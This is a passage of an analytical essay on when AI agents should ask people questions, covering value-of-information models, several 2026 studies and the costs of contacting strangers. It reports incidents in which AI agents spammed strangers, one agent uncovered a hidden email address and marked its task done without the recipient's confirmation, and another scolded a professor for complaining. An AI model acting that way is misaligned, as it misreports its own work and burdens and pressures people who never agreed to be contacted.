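*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models an AI system that asks a user about some of her preferences and guesses the rest from what is common. A rule that maximises total welfare stops asking when the group with unusual preferences is small enough, and its members get whatever suits the majority. Park and colleagues then give more weight to people who do badly, through a parameter for aversion to inequality. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each question reducing a user's welfare by 0.3 of what one correct guess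 added, and the best number of questions was four with no aversion to inequality, nine when the parameter was 5, and ten when it was 10. But in their theoretical model, where a question reduces welfare by as much as a correct guess adds, a very strong aversion can bring the best number back down to zero.

In that model, each person who answers gets a better result for herself. But most residents' answers would benefit a neighbour, so the extra weight given to the worst-off household would have to justify questioning 39 others.

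Pricing harms also implies that a large enough saving could outweigh any harm. If the plumber can save 300 by going through the bathroom, the formula compares that saving with the resident's expected annoyance. It doesn't account for the possibility that whether to open the bathroom is her decision alone, unless somebody adds her permission as a separate requirement.

### Confidence thresholds and stakes

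Many developers use a simpler rule, in which the agent asks whenever its confidence falls below a threshold such as 90%. The agent in the example would never ask under this rule, since it is 99% sure about every flat.

The value-of-information rule has no fixed threshold. For a single flat, where the building-wide supply isn't an option and a question costs 2, the agent should ask whenever the probability of medical need is between about 0.04% and 98%. Horvitz's scheduling program also asked in a middle range of probabilities, but here the range covers almost the whole scale. The question is worth most, 98, when the probability of need is 2%, because doing nothing and paying for a supply then have the same expected cost. At a probability of 50% the question is worth only 50, because the agent would pay for the supply if it didn't ask.

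When the stakes are low, the rule favors acting without asking. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a resident would rather get repair updates by text than by email, and the wrong choice would do her 5 units of harm. Knowing for certain would prevent an expected 30% × 5 = 1.5 units of harm, which is less than the 2 units that interrupting her would do. The agent should therefore send a text, though it is far less sure about this than about anybody's medical needs.

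Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with two conversations. The agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing an animal in one and 10 points for correctly diagnosing a patient in the other, and each question deducts 0.05 points. A 90% confidence threshold would end the diagnosis after nine questions with the wrong disease. The value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and got it right. With the animal, it stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. Dong and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how often the value-of-information rule outperforms a threshold.

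People seem to follow a rough version of the same rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 125 people to imagine situations such as serving a customer who wants to know what drinks there are. When they were unsure what kind of drink the customer wanted, they tended to ask the customer if the list was long and read out the whole list if it was short. Another experiment, with 120 people, used possible mistakes ranging from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. A little uncertainty raised people's rating of a clarifying question by about 20 points out of 100, and further uncertainty made no clear difference. A more serious mistake raised the rating by only about 4.5 points. An agent that copied human habits would therefore probably lean towards asking when it was unsure and give too little weight to how serious a mistake would be.

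### Two tests with language models

Dong and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. Two were guessing games, one with 100 animals and the other with 15 diseases. In the third, the agent predicted someone's next choice of flight from five earlier choices. The fourth was an online shopping task with details such as size and colour removed from the request. The language model supplied most of the numbers, including the probabilities, and also proposed questions and simulated how the user might answer. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question. They compared this agent with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they judged it necessary, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold.

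The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 1.36 points in the guessing games. The results section shows a gap of 2.65 points, with the new method scoring 14.14 against 11.49, but that figure comes from a different comparison.

- The 1.36 is for Gemini, with a cost of 0.05 per question. The value-of-information agent scored 5.01, and the best rival, which always asked five questions, scored 3.65.
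- The 14.14 is for GPT-4.1, with a cost of 0.01. The 11.49 is the best result for a confidence threshold, but a threshold was not the best rival. An agent with a fixed allowance of 20 questions scored 14.40, slightly more than the new method.

The 1.36 gain is also doubtful. For the same model, games and question cost, the paper's appendix gives the value-of-information agent 4.05 and the best rival 3.79, a gain of only 0.26. At question costs of 0.10 and 0.20, the agent scored 0.90 and 0.96 less than the best rival, which never asked anything at 0.20. An agent that calculated correctly would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so this one must have overestimated what its questions were worth.

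The flight task is better evidence for the method. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the method asked 1.5 questions on average and predicted choices as well as an agent that always asked four.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar agent, REVOIR. It writes down several guesses about what the user means, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions. One of their tests used ADAPT, a text-based kitchen simulation where the agent cooks for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for the people in the examples and 56.0% for new people. A model that other researchers trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored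 about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

The other test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that exists in several versions. One language model was given the intended meaning and played the user, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored up to 0.553 after 5.6 questions, while answering immediately scored 0.495. ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons in steps and chooses when to ask, scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions. ReAct therefore achieved most of REVOIR's gain over answering immediately without explicitly calculating whether a question was worth asking. A version of ReAct that uses more computation, generating 20 responses at each turn and picking one, scored 0.564 at best.

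Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did well on these questions without asking for clarification, by listing all the actors who had played Santa. The temporary supply for the whole building works the same way. An action that suits every possibility reduces the value of asking, and sometimes it takes so few resources that the question is unnecessary.

In both studies, the agent asks the person it is helping. Neither study tests whether the calculation works when the agent has to guess the stakes for a stranger who may have reasons to exaggerate.

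### When acting first and accepting a correction works better

REVOIR can also compare asking with acting first and letting the user correct the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the factual questions once with the conversation ending at the agent's answer, and once with a user who could reject the answer and explain. With the largest word allowance, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation. It received 1.3 corrections per conversation, and its score rose slightly, from 0.553 to 0.562. With the smallest allowance, it also asked fewer questions, but the total of questions and corrections rose from 1.9 to 2.2. Most of the other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible.

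Acting first can be better than asking. Suppose the agent guesses correctly with probability *p*, and a correction takes the user effort *k* and completely undoes a wrong guess. Acting first then takes an expected effort of (1 − *p*)*k* from the user, while asking takes effort *c* every time. If correcting the agent takes no more effort than answering it, acting first is better whenever the agent has any chance of being right, because the user only has to respond after a wrong guess.

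Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user saw every answer and could object straight away, but it sometimes misjudged them. People from the researchers' university judged 89 of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user on 72. They were satisfied with 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected and dissatisfied with 7 of the 71 it had accepted.

A resident can correct the agent only if she hears about the plan, knows whom to tell and tells them in time. If this happens with probability *s*, and an uncorrected mistake causes harm *H*, the expected loss from acting first is (1 − *p*)[*sk* + (1 − *s*)*H*]. Even if nine out of ten residents in need would object in time, the remaining tenth adds 1% × 10% × 5,000 = 5 per flat, which already exceeds the loss of 2 from asking. Many people outside the conversation would probably be far less likely to object in time.

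Acting first can still make sense for outsiders when they see the effect immediately and can easily reverse it. If the agent puts a residents' meeting in everyone's calendar, anyone can decline before much has happened. For the shut-off, the agent could announce the evening slot a week ahead and ask people to reply if it causes a problem. This is a query, even though it resembles acting first, because everyone still has to read the announcement and the agent still has to interpret silence.

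### When in a task to ask

An answer can change only what the agent hasn't yet done or can still undo. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a limit on the value of an answer at time *t*: VoI(*t*) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)), where *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half of them did, and the agent can't undo those, the answer is worth at most half what it was worth at the start.

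Gulati and colleagues measured the effect by removing information from the instructions for 84 task variants and then supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks with software tools and for code repair.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Full instructions |
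|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, and learning it late didn't help at all. The results mostly don't support the abstract's stronger claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. The clearest case of harm is a missing input in the tool tasks, where success fell from 0.33 to 0.25. In code repair, the agent still did much better with a late answer than with none, perhaps because it can rewrite code it has already written. Each result is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office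 work, the agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models, none of them current, decide when to ask in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent that asks this late might well contact residents after it has booked the plumber.

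The cost of a late question depends on what the agent can still reverse. Suppose the hire firm needs three days' notice for a temporary supply, and the agent asks the residents only the day before the repair. There is a one in three chance that somebody needs water, in which case the agent can still postpone the repair at a cost of, say, 600. This raises the expected cost of the plan from 40 to about 240, but asking is still much better than doing nothing. Once the water is off, an answer can help only with the emergency. An agent waiting for replies should therefore do the reversible work first, such as collecting quotes or reserving a slot it can cancel for free, and leave binding commitments until last.

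In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) find another reason to ask early. In their model, several agents rely on the same person for answers, and each can search its records, work on other parts of its task, or submit a question. An agent with other work left can do better by asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In that case the person has received a notification but doesn't have to answer.

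Their model also shows when to stop searching. Suppose someone has a medical need, there is a 50% chance that the maintenance records mention it, and each search finds an existing mention 80% of the time. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the next has about a 13% chance, because the records probably don't mention the need.

Wang and colleagues show that no ranking of questions that considers each task separately is always optimal, because every question delays the others. They assume a central controller that sees all the questions waiting for one person. But a resident may hear from the landlord's agent, the water company's agent and a delivery firm's agent on the same day, and usually nobody coordinates these agents.

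### An overconfident agent may never ask

The main objection to this calculation is that it relies on the agent's own belief, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the agent thinks each flat has a 0.01% chance of medical need when the true figure is 1%. It then values full answers from all 40 households at about 20. Since asking costs 80, it sends no message. It doesn't hire a supply either, because it estimates the expected cost of doing nothing at only 20, when the true figure is 2,000. An agent that is completely certain values every question at zero, whatever the stakes, because it expects no answer to surprise it. It therefore never asks, and may never find out that it was wrong.

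Because the stakes are high, the agent in this example asks as long as it puts the probability of need above 0.04%, so it could underestimate the true figure by a factor of about 24 and still send the message. An error of that size is quite possible for rare needs that don't appear in the records. The agent's design may also cause one. For the factual questions, REVOIR kept only five guesses about what the user meant. If an agent did this for a household and none of the five guesses mentioned medical equipment, it would in effect give that possibility a probability of zero.

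In experiments, agents have asked both too many questions and too few. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing patients, and their agent asked too much when the penalty for asking was high. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when it used ReAct instead of the formula and its reasoning effort was set above low. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check whether it had understood the request. These tests also start from requests that the researchers knew to be ambiguous, so they contain few of the cases that the objection mainly concerns, which look perfectly clear to the agent.

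**Wider priors.** The agent can allow for the possibility that its records are uninformative. Suppose it gives this a 10% probability and in that case uses the general rate of 1%. Its estimate for each flat rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, full answers become worth about 214, and it asks. The allowance has to raise the average probability of harm, because the expected loss here depends only on that average. Spreading the belief more widely around the same average isn't enough. The 10% also needs a basis, preferably a record of how often similar agents have missed such needs. If developers set it too high for every conceivable harm, the agent will ask about everything.

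The agent can run random audits, in which it asks everyone in a random share of buildings, even where it calculates that asking isn't worthwhile. If the true rate is 1%, each audit of 40 flats has a 33% chance of finding at least one household in need, while the overconfident agent expects this in only 0.4% of buildings. After five audits, the chance of finding at least one is 87%, with a total interruption burden of 400. The agent has to choose the buildings at random, because if it audits only the cases it feels unsure about, it will never check those where it is confident but wrong. The drawback is that audits interrupt people who aren't the agent's users, while much of the benefit goes to residents of other buildings.

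Audits seem the most useful of these replies when an agent does many similar jobs, because they can show how wide the priors should be. They help little with the first building, where a mistake could already be irreversible.

**Worst-case regret.** The agent can ignore probabilities and choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse a plan turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose that at most two households need water for medical care. The worst-case regret is 9,800 for doing nothing and 1,200 for supplying the whole building, which would be unnecessary if nobody needed the water. Asking everyone and acting on correct answers has a regret of at most 80, so the agent asks, however confident it is. But if both households might miss the message or misread it, the worst-case regret for asking rises to 9,880, and supplying the building becomes the safest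 plan. Somebody also has to decide which harms count as possible, because otherwise the agent would have to ask 40 households about every harm it could imagine.

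## What questions cost people who are not the agent's users

The shut-off calculation assigned each household an interruption cost of 2 for receiving the agent's question. This figure is supposed to cover the recipient's time and attention, her loss of privacy, and any worry the question causes. One way to estimate it is from the value of her time. If a resident takes three minutes to read and answer the message and another three to get back to what she was doing, and her time is worth 20 an hour, the question costs her 2. For some people, though, each of the other burdens is greater than the lost time.

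### Time, privacy, worry and pressure

A question can burden a resident in at least five ways:

- She has to read it and, if she replies, work out an answer. Choosing between two time slots takes seconds, but listing everything the household needs water for may take a conversation with a carer.
- She has to recover from the interruption, which takes longer if she was concentrating or had just got a child to sleep.
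- Her answer may disclose private facts. If she writes that she needs water for dialysis, her landlord learns about her kidneys, and the message may stay in the landlord's files long after the repair.
- The message may worry her. A burglar would also like to know whether anyone will be at home on Tuesday morning, and she may not be able to tell whether the agent is genuine.
- She may feel that she has to reply. A tenant depends on her landlord, and ignoring the landlord's agent may seem risky even when the message describes an answer as optional.

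Some households bear more of these burdens than others. If four of the 40 households spend an hour worrying about the message, the average cost per household doubles from 2 to 4. Asking about the shut-off would still be worthwhile, because full answers were worth 29 per household. The exact cost matters more for minor questions, such as whether a resident prefers texts or emails.

### Measured costs of interruptions

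Someone working at a desk may need more than three minutes to recover from an interruption. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. People who responded to an email or message alert spent about 10 minutes on the diversion, then another 10 to 15 before they resumed focused work on the original task. If their time is valued at 20 an hour, that would cost 7 or 8 rather than 2. Some of them probably wanted a break anyway, so the alert may not have caused the whole delay.

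Measures of lost time and work quality can also miss the strain that interruptions cause. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had 48 students answer emails in a simulated office job. When the researchers interrupted them, the students finished faster with no loss of quality, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort.

CoBot, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, has no arms, so it has to ask people nearby to press lift buttons for it. Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and Anind Dey (2012) found in *Is Someone in This Office Available to Help Me?* that several people in the building were willing to help, but that their work limited when they could. An available person was not always close by, so they designed a route planner that accounted for people's likely availability.

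In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) tested whether better timing helps. They had 42 people build wooden structures, with breaks in between, while a robot came in to ask for help. Depending on the participant, the robot's timing was random, chosen by a person watching a video feed, or chosen by a program from cues such as where the participant was looking. The program interrupted people less often and at better moments, which made the robot more efficient. Participants found the robot more considerate, but they did not get significantly more building done.

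Banerjee and colleagues note that earlier studies found clear losses from badly timed interruptions during on-screen tasks but not physical ones, perhaps because people can still see a physical task and choose when to switch. An agent that sends email can't see whether the recipient is busy, though the recipient can at least decide when to read the message. Giving the agent access to that person's camera or calendar would improve its timing but also invade their privacy.

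*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) also reports a gap between performance and experience. Thirty people memorised ten words and walked to a workstation while a robot fetched the pen they would need there. In 15 of each person's trials, the robot asked where they were going. The questions made recall only slightly worse, but participants rated the robot as significantly less helpful than when it asked nothing. It always brought the right pen, even after a wrong answer. The trial without questions always came first, so boredom may explain part of the lower rating.

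*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) studied bystanders rather than a robot's teammates. In virtual reality, 24 people met a delivery robot that needed someone to step aside, press a traffic-light button or push it free. They found spoken requests less polite and more uncomfortable than the alternatives. They were more willing to help when the robot projected a simple game onto the pavement, especially when helping took more effort. Designers can therefore get more help without reducing the work involved, so a high response rate doesn't show that a request is a small burden.

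Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Most of what is known about how contact burdens people who have not agreed to it comes from incidents.

### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

In the AI Village project, the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers, a group chat and email accounts, and sets them goals. On 22 December 2025, the organisers told ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators.

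Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. At least one of the times in it looks wrong. It lists a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but in the agents' log the email to him seems to have gone out at 18:28 on the same clock.

That log comes from *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025), in which the programmer Simon Willison reconstructed how Claude Opus 4.5 came to email Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals email addresses hidden on GitHub profiles. After clicking "Send", it saw Gmail's notice that the message had been sent and checked that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. It then recorded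 the act of kindness as complete without confirming that Pike appreciated it. Pike responded with a furious public post.

AI Digest's summary gives a total of 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed positive response. Van Rossum and the developer Dan Abramov both complained, and Abramov wanted confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and then to stop commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub.

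Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that he thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but that the reaction was more negative than the organisers had predicted. He may well be right about the time, since a thank-you note takes a minute to read. But he and the agents misjudged how strangers would feel about getting one. An agent that estimates how much its questions will burden people is also inferring something about people it hasn't asked.

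### Offers and appeals from iLands

iLands is a platform where users create AI agents with their own identities, memories and goals. According to Mint (2026), it opened to the public on 27 July 2026. The agents need tokens to pay for computing, and Inc. Russia reports that an agent without tokens becomes dormant. Users buy about 80% of the tokens, but agents can also try to earn them by selling services.

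In September, many of these agents tried to sell their services by email. The journalist Ernie Smith received half a dozen messages in two days (*The Worst Spam Emails*, Tedium, 2026). *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 404 Media, 2026) lists an offer to fact-check an article for $20 and another to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told 404 Media that he had received about 40 emails in a week.

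*Nature* reported on the emails on 25 September, and Mint and Inc. Russia recount its story. By then, Sebo had counted more than 50 in a week. Most of the senders asked him for money, as a donation or as payment for services. He answered none of the emails, partly because there were so many and partly because he didn't know how to respond.

An AI agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, for data about possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent identified itself as an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett still declined, because the data were sensitive and he didn't know where they would end up. newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας* adds that he didn't know who would have access to them or who would benefit.

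Recipients can react differently to the same kind of message. When an agent offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20, saying the money would help it survive, he was mostly amused. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, Horgan (2026) introduces an email from an agent called Wren by writing that AI "freaks me out".

The AI Village agents mostly sent thank-you emails, and the iLands agents mostly sent offers and appeals for money. These emails show how unwanted contact can burden people, but not how people react when an agent asks about their preferences. Someone who resents a stranger's sales pitch may be glad that an agent asked before shutting off her water.

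An agent called ColonistOne emailed researchers real questions, though not about their preferences. It asked whether it had merely reinvented a result from their field and, if not, what it should read. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, it sent 2,150 emails between June and early September 2026, including about 50 story pitches to journalists, and about 60 researchers replied. These figures come from the agent and its operator. Some researchers answered in detail, while others were angry or told it not to write again. If the other 2,090 or so recipients each spent half a minute on the email, they lost more than 17 hours in total.

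### How worthwhile questions add up to a harmful total

iLands founder Kaixin Tang told Sebo that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no person coordinating the emails. If that is right, many agents may have decided independently to write to him. One email that mentions his research and asks for a reply is a small nuisance, and its sender may have had no idea that dozens of others were on their way.

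Questions that are worthwhile individually may not be worthwhile together, because agents may ignore the burden on the recipient and each message can make the others more burdensome. Suppose every question is worth 5 to its sender. A single question in a week places a burden of 1 on the recipient, and each additional one raises the burden of every question that week by 0.2, because she has more to sort through and may miss something important.

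| Questions in the week | Value to the senders | Cost to the recipient | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| 20 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| 40 | 200 | 352 | −152 |

The net benefit is highest with 10 or 11 questions. An agent that knew about 19 others would still send the 20th, because that question is worth 5 and its burden on the recipient is 4.8. The agent would be ignoring the 0.2 that its question adds to the burden of each of the other 19, a total of 3.8. An agent that thinks it is alone expects a burden of 1 and sends its question however many others there are.

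Wang and colleagues account for part of this problem in a model where several agents share one person's attention. The model includes one cost for notifying the person and another for the time she spends answering. The notification cost affects how hard an agent looks for the answer before asking. In one example where answering costs 1, an agent asks at once if notifying costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

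Wang and colleagues coordinate the agents by estimating, for each pair of tasks, the loss from sharing the same person. Suppose two agents can do nothing until she answers, she is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. She should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2. Agents that ignore these losses ask too often and search too little. In 864 simulated cases, the coordinated policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible loss on average, and it reduced losses by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules.

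Unrelated agents that write to a stranger have no central controller like the one in the model, and each has little reason to admit that its own question is less urgent than another company's. In the model, the fiftieth notification is also the same burden as the first, and the person always answers correctly if she is available and gets to the question. A real recipient may give up and ignore every message, as Sebo did, including any that matter to her.

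The model also assumes that the person answering is the one who delegated the tasks, so adding all the costs together makes sense. In one example, allowing the agent to withdraw questions reduces the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. But the cost of notifying the person and taking up her time rises from 1.00 to 1.75, because the agent now asks immediately instead of searching first. She may not mind, since her task finishes sooner. If the agent asked a stranger instead, the stranger would bear the extra 0.75 while the principal saved 0.80.

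### Ways to limit contact

An agent can batch its questions by collecting them and sending them in one message. If each notification imposes 1.5 units of burden on a resident and each answer adds 0.5, three separate questions impose 6 units, while one message with all three imposes 3. If the agent finds an answer in the records before sending the message, it can delete that question. Batching does little for someone who hears once from each of 50 agents, unless her email provider combines their messages into a digest. It also delays answers, so it doesn't suit urgent questions.

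**Contact limits.** ColonistOne could send at most 50 emails a day, but this didn't reduce what any one recipient had to read. Somebody in Sebo's position needs a limit on the total he receives from all agents. Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was reviewing rate limits, duplicate messages from different agents and controls to stop contact. A platform can enforce such limits only on its own agents. A strict limit could also block an important question if sales pitches had already used it up, and if urgent messages were exempt, many senders would call theirs urgent.

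The agent also has to respect a refusal. When a professor complained to ColonistOne's operator about the agent's emails, ColonistOne wrote to the professor to criticise this way of complaining.

**Payment.** Contacting strangers is cheap for the sender. ColonistOne costs its operator $80 to $100 a month to run, so even if it had done nothing else, each email would have cost about 12 to 14 cents. Paying each recipient a dollar would have added $2,150, probably enough to make the operator reconsider. In the shut-off example, the owner could pay each household 2 and still have a net gain of 1,080. But payments attract careless answers from people who only want the money, and 2 is poor compensation for revealing an illness. If the agent pays only those who reply, people who read the message without replying get nothing for their time.

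**Opt-in lists.** After the complaints, the AI Village agents built a prototype website where people could ask for help, with consent boxes and limits on use. The organisers had not approved it by the end of the day. An opt-in list suits favours and surveys, where leaving people out does little harm. It works badly for a water shut-off, because a household with a dialysis machine may never have signed up. Residents could instead choose how and at what times the agent contacts them about things that affect their homes.

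**Public notice with a way to object.** The agent can post a notice in the entrance hall asking only people with a problem to reply. Suppose reading it is a burden of 0.5 for each household and replying adds 1.5. With a 1% chance of medical need in each flat, the expected total burden is about 21, compared with 80 for a direct question to everyone. But each household in need that misses the notice suffers a harm of 5,000. If 3% of such households missed it, the expected harm would cancel out the reduction in burden, assuming that everyone would have answered a direct question.

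For the shut-off, the agent should therefore put all its questions in one direct message to each flat. A notice would be enough if the owner were repainting the stairwell and could easily change the date.

### Spam law and telling people that the sender is an AI

Spam laws in Europe and the United States mainly concern advertising. Under Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, companies generally need a person's consent before sending her marketing emails, with an exception for existing customers. They may not hide on whose behalf they are writing, and must give an address where she can ask them to stop. The American CAN-SPAM Act doesn't require prior consent, but commercial emails must include a way to opt out, and senders have ten business days to honour the request. Many of the iLands messages offered paid services, so they probably needed an opt-out from the start.

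A landlord's question about a repair isn't advertising, so these rules mostly don't apply to it. They probably don't cover the AI Village's thank-you notes either. ColonistOne is harder to classify. Its operator had assigned it to market a social network, but the agent said it wasn't selling anything in its emails.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation also needs a legal basis to use someone's contact details. This can be a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. A landlord can justify using an address that a tenant gave for repairs much more easily than an agent's operator can justify using one taken from a code repository.

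Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious from the context. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty falls on the company that supplies the system, not on the landlord who uses it. An agent that emails residents and reads their replies probably counts as interacting with them directly.

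Disclosure prevents one kind of deception, but the resident still has to read the message and decide whether to trust it. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier reproduces an email whose sender introduced itself as an AI agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Knowing it was an AI did not make the message more useful to him. Barnett also knew he was dealing with an AI, and it didn't tell him where his data would go.

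Before a resident mentions her dialysis machine, she needs to know who the agent works for, who will read her answer, how long they will keep it and what happens if she doesn't reply. Article 50 requires none of this, although the General Data Protection Regulation requires much of it when an organisation collects personal data from her. The message could explain all of this in a few sentences, but the other 39 households would then have slightly more to read.

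## When consent is required although the answer is predictable

In the calculations so far, the agent asks residents in order to find out what they want. In this case, it is already 95% sure that the resident would agree to let workers reach the joint behind the bathroom wall through the flat. The job takes an hour, and doing it from the flat instead of from the stairwell would save the owner 200.

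Wanting an outcome is different from permitting an act, though. The resident may want the joint repaired, and may even prefer the plumber to come through her bathroom, without having allowed anybody to enter on Tuesday. She can also permit something she doesn't want, such as letting the plumber in as a favour to her neighbours when she would rather have the flat to herself. Consent is a person's actual permission, and it makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

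### Why a confident prediction may not be enough

The argument for asking the resident anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some acts wrong a person unless she permits them, and sending a plumber into her home is one of them.
2. Permission is something that she gives.
3. A prediction that she would give permission is not her giving it.
4. So an agent that has only a prediction must ask her or stay out of the flat.

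The philosopher Arthur Ripstein supports the first premise with the example of a man who lets himself into a stranger's empty house, naps on the bed and leaves everything as he found it. The stranger loses nothing and never finds out, but most people would say that he wronged her. Someone who thinks that only harm matters will disagree, but may still want agents to follow the rule. If an agent sent plumbers into 1,000 homes because it was 95% sure that each resident would agree, and its confidence was accurate, plumbers would enter about 50 homes against the resident's wishes, and nobody could rely on a locked door to keep people out.

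The first premise needs exceptions. If water is pouring through the ceiling below and nobody answers the phone, the plumber may go in. The resident may also have already given permission. Many English tenancies contain an implied term that lets the landlord enter to inspect the state of repair after 24 hours' written notice. So the agent should read the lease before asking, although a term about inspections may not cover an hour of drilling.

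Philosophers disagree more about the second and third premises.

### Consent as a state of mind or a communication

Hurd and Larry Alexander think consent is entirely a state of mind. For Hurd, a person consents when she intends the act to happen, and for Alexander, when she intends to give up her complaint against it. David Owens and Tom Dougherty think a person must express her consent. According to Owens, people have an interest in controlling whether an act wrongs them, separate from their interest in what happens to them, and they exercise that control by communicating. Dougherty (2019) says in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that consent always requires public behaviour, and that this behaviour must be a communication when the stakes are high.

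Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016) that people can consent without communicating it, though they accept that a promise must be communicated. In one of their examples, Jane wants Jim to come to her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. They think this counts against Dougherty, since Jane wanted Jim there and nobody told him so. Dougherty replies that Jane acted publicly by speaking to Ken, which may be enough for something as minor as a party.

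The agent could easily face a similar case. Suppose the resident decides that the plumber may come in and tells the caretaker, who forgets to pass it on. On the mental view she has consented, but the agent has no idea. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, uses Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is acting without the necessary consent, and culpability, which is acting without believing that the consent exists. If the agent sent the plumber in, it would do no wrong on the mental view but would still be culpable.

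On the mental view, consent is a decision the resident has already made in her own mind, so an agent can predict that she would say yes without knowing whether she has consented. Suppose that none of 100 residents has heard about the joint, that 95 would say yes if the agent asked, and that 20 of those 95 decided long ago to let the landlord's plumbers come in at any time. On the mental view, the agent has permission only from those 20. Even if it knew for certain that a particular resident would say yes, the chance that she was one of the 20 would rise only from 20% to 21% (20 in 95), so the prediction is almost no evidence that she has decided anything.

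An agent's confidence that someone would consent lowers the expected seriousness of the wrong it does by not asking, but doesn't give it permission. Dougherty grants that acting without someone's expressed consent is much worse when it is also against her will. By the same reasoning, a plumber who enters without asking wrongs a resident who would have agreed, but the wrong is much less serious than if the resident would have refused.

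Silence is also weak evidence of consent. Dougherty's *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* quotes Yale University's policy on sexual consent, which requires a clear yes and does not accept the absence of a no. *Why communication is needed for consent* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) explains that if consent has to be communicated, such policies enforce what morality already requires. If consent is a state of mind, they demand more, as a precaution. An agent has good reason to take that precaution, since it knows residents only through their messages and records. An agent that writes "The plumber will come in on Tuesday unless you object" would treat a resident who never opened the message as if she had agreed.

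### Hypothetical consent

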